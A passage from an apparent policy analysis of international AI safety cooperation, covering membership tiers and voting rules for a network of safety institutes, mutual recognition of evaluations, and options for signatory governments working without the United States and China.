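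Publishing the entry criteria, which is the usual reply, would help a country held back only by capacity, because it would know what it lacked and could work on getting it. The reply is less convincing for China, which may be kept out for geopolitical reasons that hiring more testers wouldn't change. IAPS, for example, suggested associate status for countries that do significant safety work but that core members don't want to work with closely because of weak security or geopolitics.

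The voting rule may also matter more than the criteria. Suppose ten members vote on an applicant that meets every requirement, and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting for an unrelated reason. The applicant would get in only 35 percent of the time if the vote had to be unanimous, but 93 percent of the time if eight votes were enough. An eight-vote rule wouldn't force any member to share secrets with a country it distrusts, because an outvoted member could still use originator control to keep its own files from the newcomer.

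Another barrier is the cost of an institute that can handle transcripts. IAPS thought it might be wasteful for every country to build one, and mentioned regional institutes and joint funding as alternatives. A shared African or Central American institute could apply for the core tier even if none of its members could do so alone. Without that kind of help, the criteria would mostly keep access with the governments that already have it.

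At the October meeting, Türkiye's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, proposed admitting all willing countries to the International Network and having countries recognise each other's safety evaluations, Sabah reported. Open membership would do little harm while the Network mainly shares methods that it publishes anyway. Mutual recognition is riskier, because a developer could take its model to the most lenient institute and every other country would have to accept the result. Countries could limit that risk by recognising only evaluations that follow a common method and pass a random spot check.

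The tiers do the least damage when they restrict only access to the dangerous details. An associate that gets every warning on the same day as the core members loses little. If the core members also keep the warnings to themselves, no criteria will make the arrangement look fair to the countries outside.

### Working without the United States and China

The Call's supporters could do some of this by themselves. They could test open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones, pool the results and warn every UN member. Their warnings would come months after the best closed models had reached the same level, but that is also when anyone with enough computing power can get the capability. They could also share incident reports and help countries such as Moldova with their defences.

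For closed models, the six governments would need the developers' help. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call although their own government did not, so they could in principle send early warnings directly to Norway or Bahrain. Google and Meta have not signed. After the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from Britain in September, Anthropic appeared to comply, and a voluntary promise to six governments would probably not withstand such a request either. A good test will be whether any of the six learns of a dangerous capability before the next big American launch.

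The signatories have some leverage. The EU can make demands of any company that wants to sell there, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Using either to extract secret findings from American companies would invite retaliation from the US government, which controls most of the access, so these threats are best kept for serious cases.

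Verification is much harder without the United States and China, the two largest AI powers. An agency that can't enter their data centres, or monitor them remotely, can't tell anyone whether a secret model is safe. Belfield's plan would lose its main incentive if the United States stayed out. If China stayed out, American companies would complain that only they had to submit to monitoring.

A body that collects summaries and makes recommendations requires far less of both countries, and they already accept such a body in finance. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that on November 26 Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release. Canada would be more likely to bring both countries into its board if it dropped testing of unreleased models, at least at first,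 and asked them only for warnings they were already prepared to make public.
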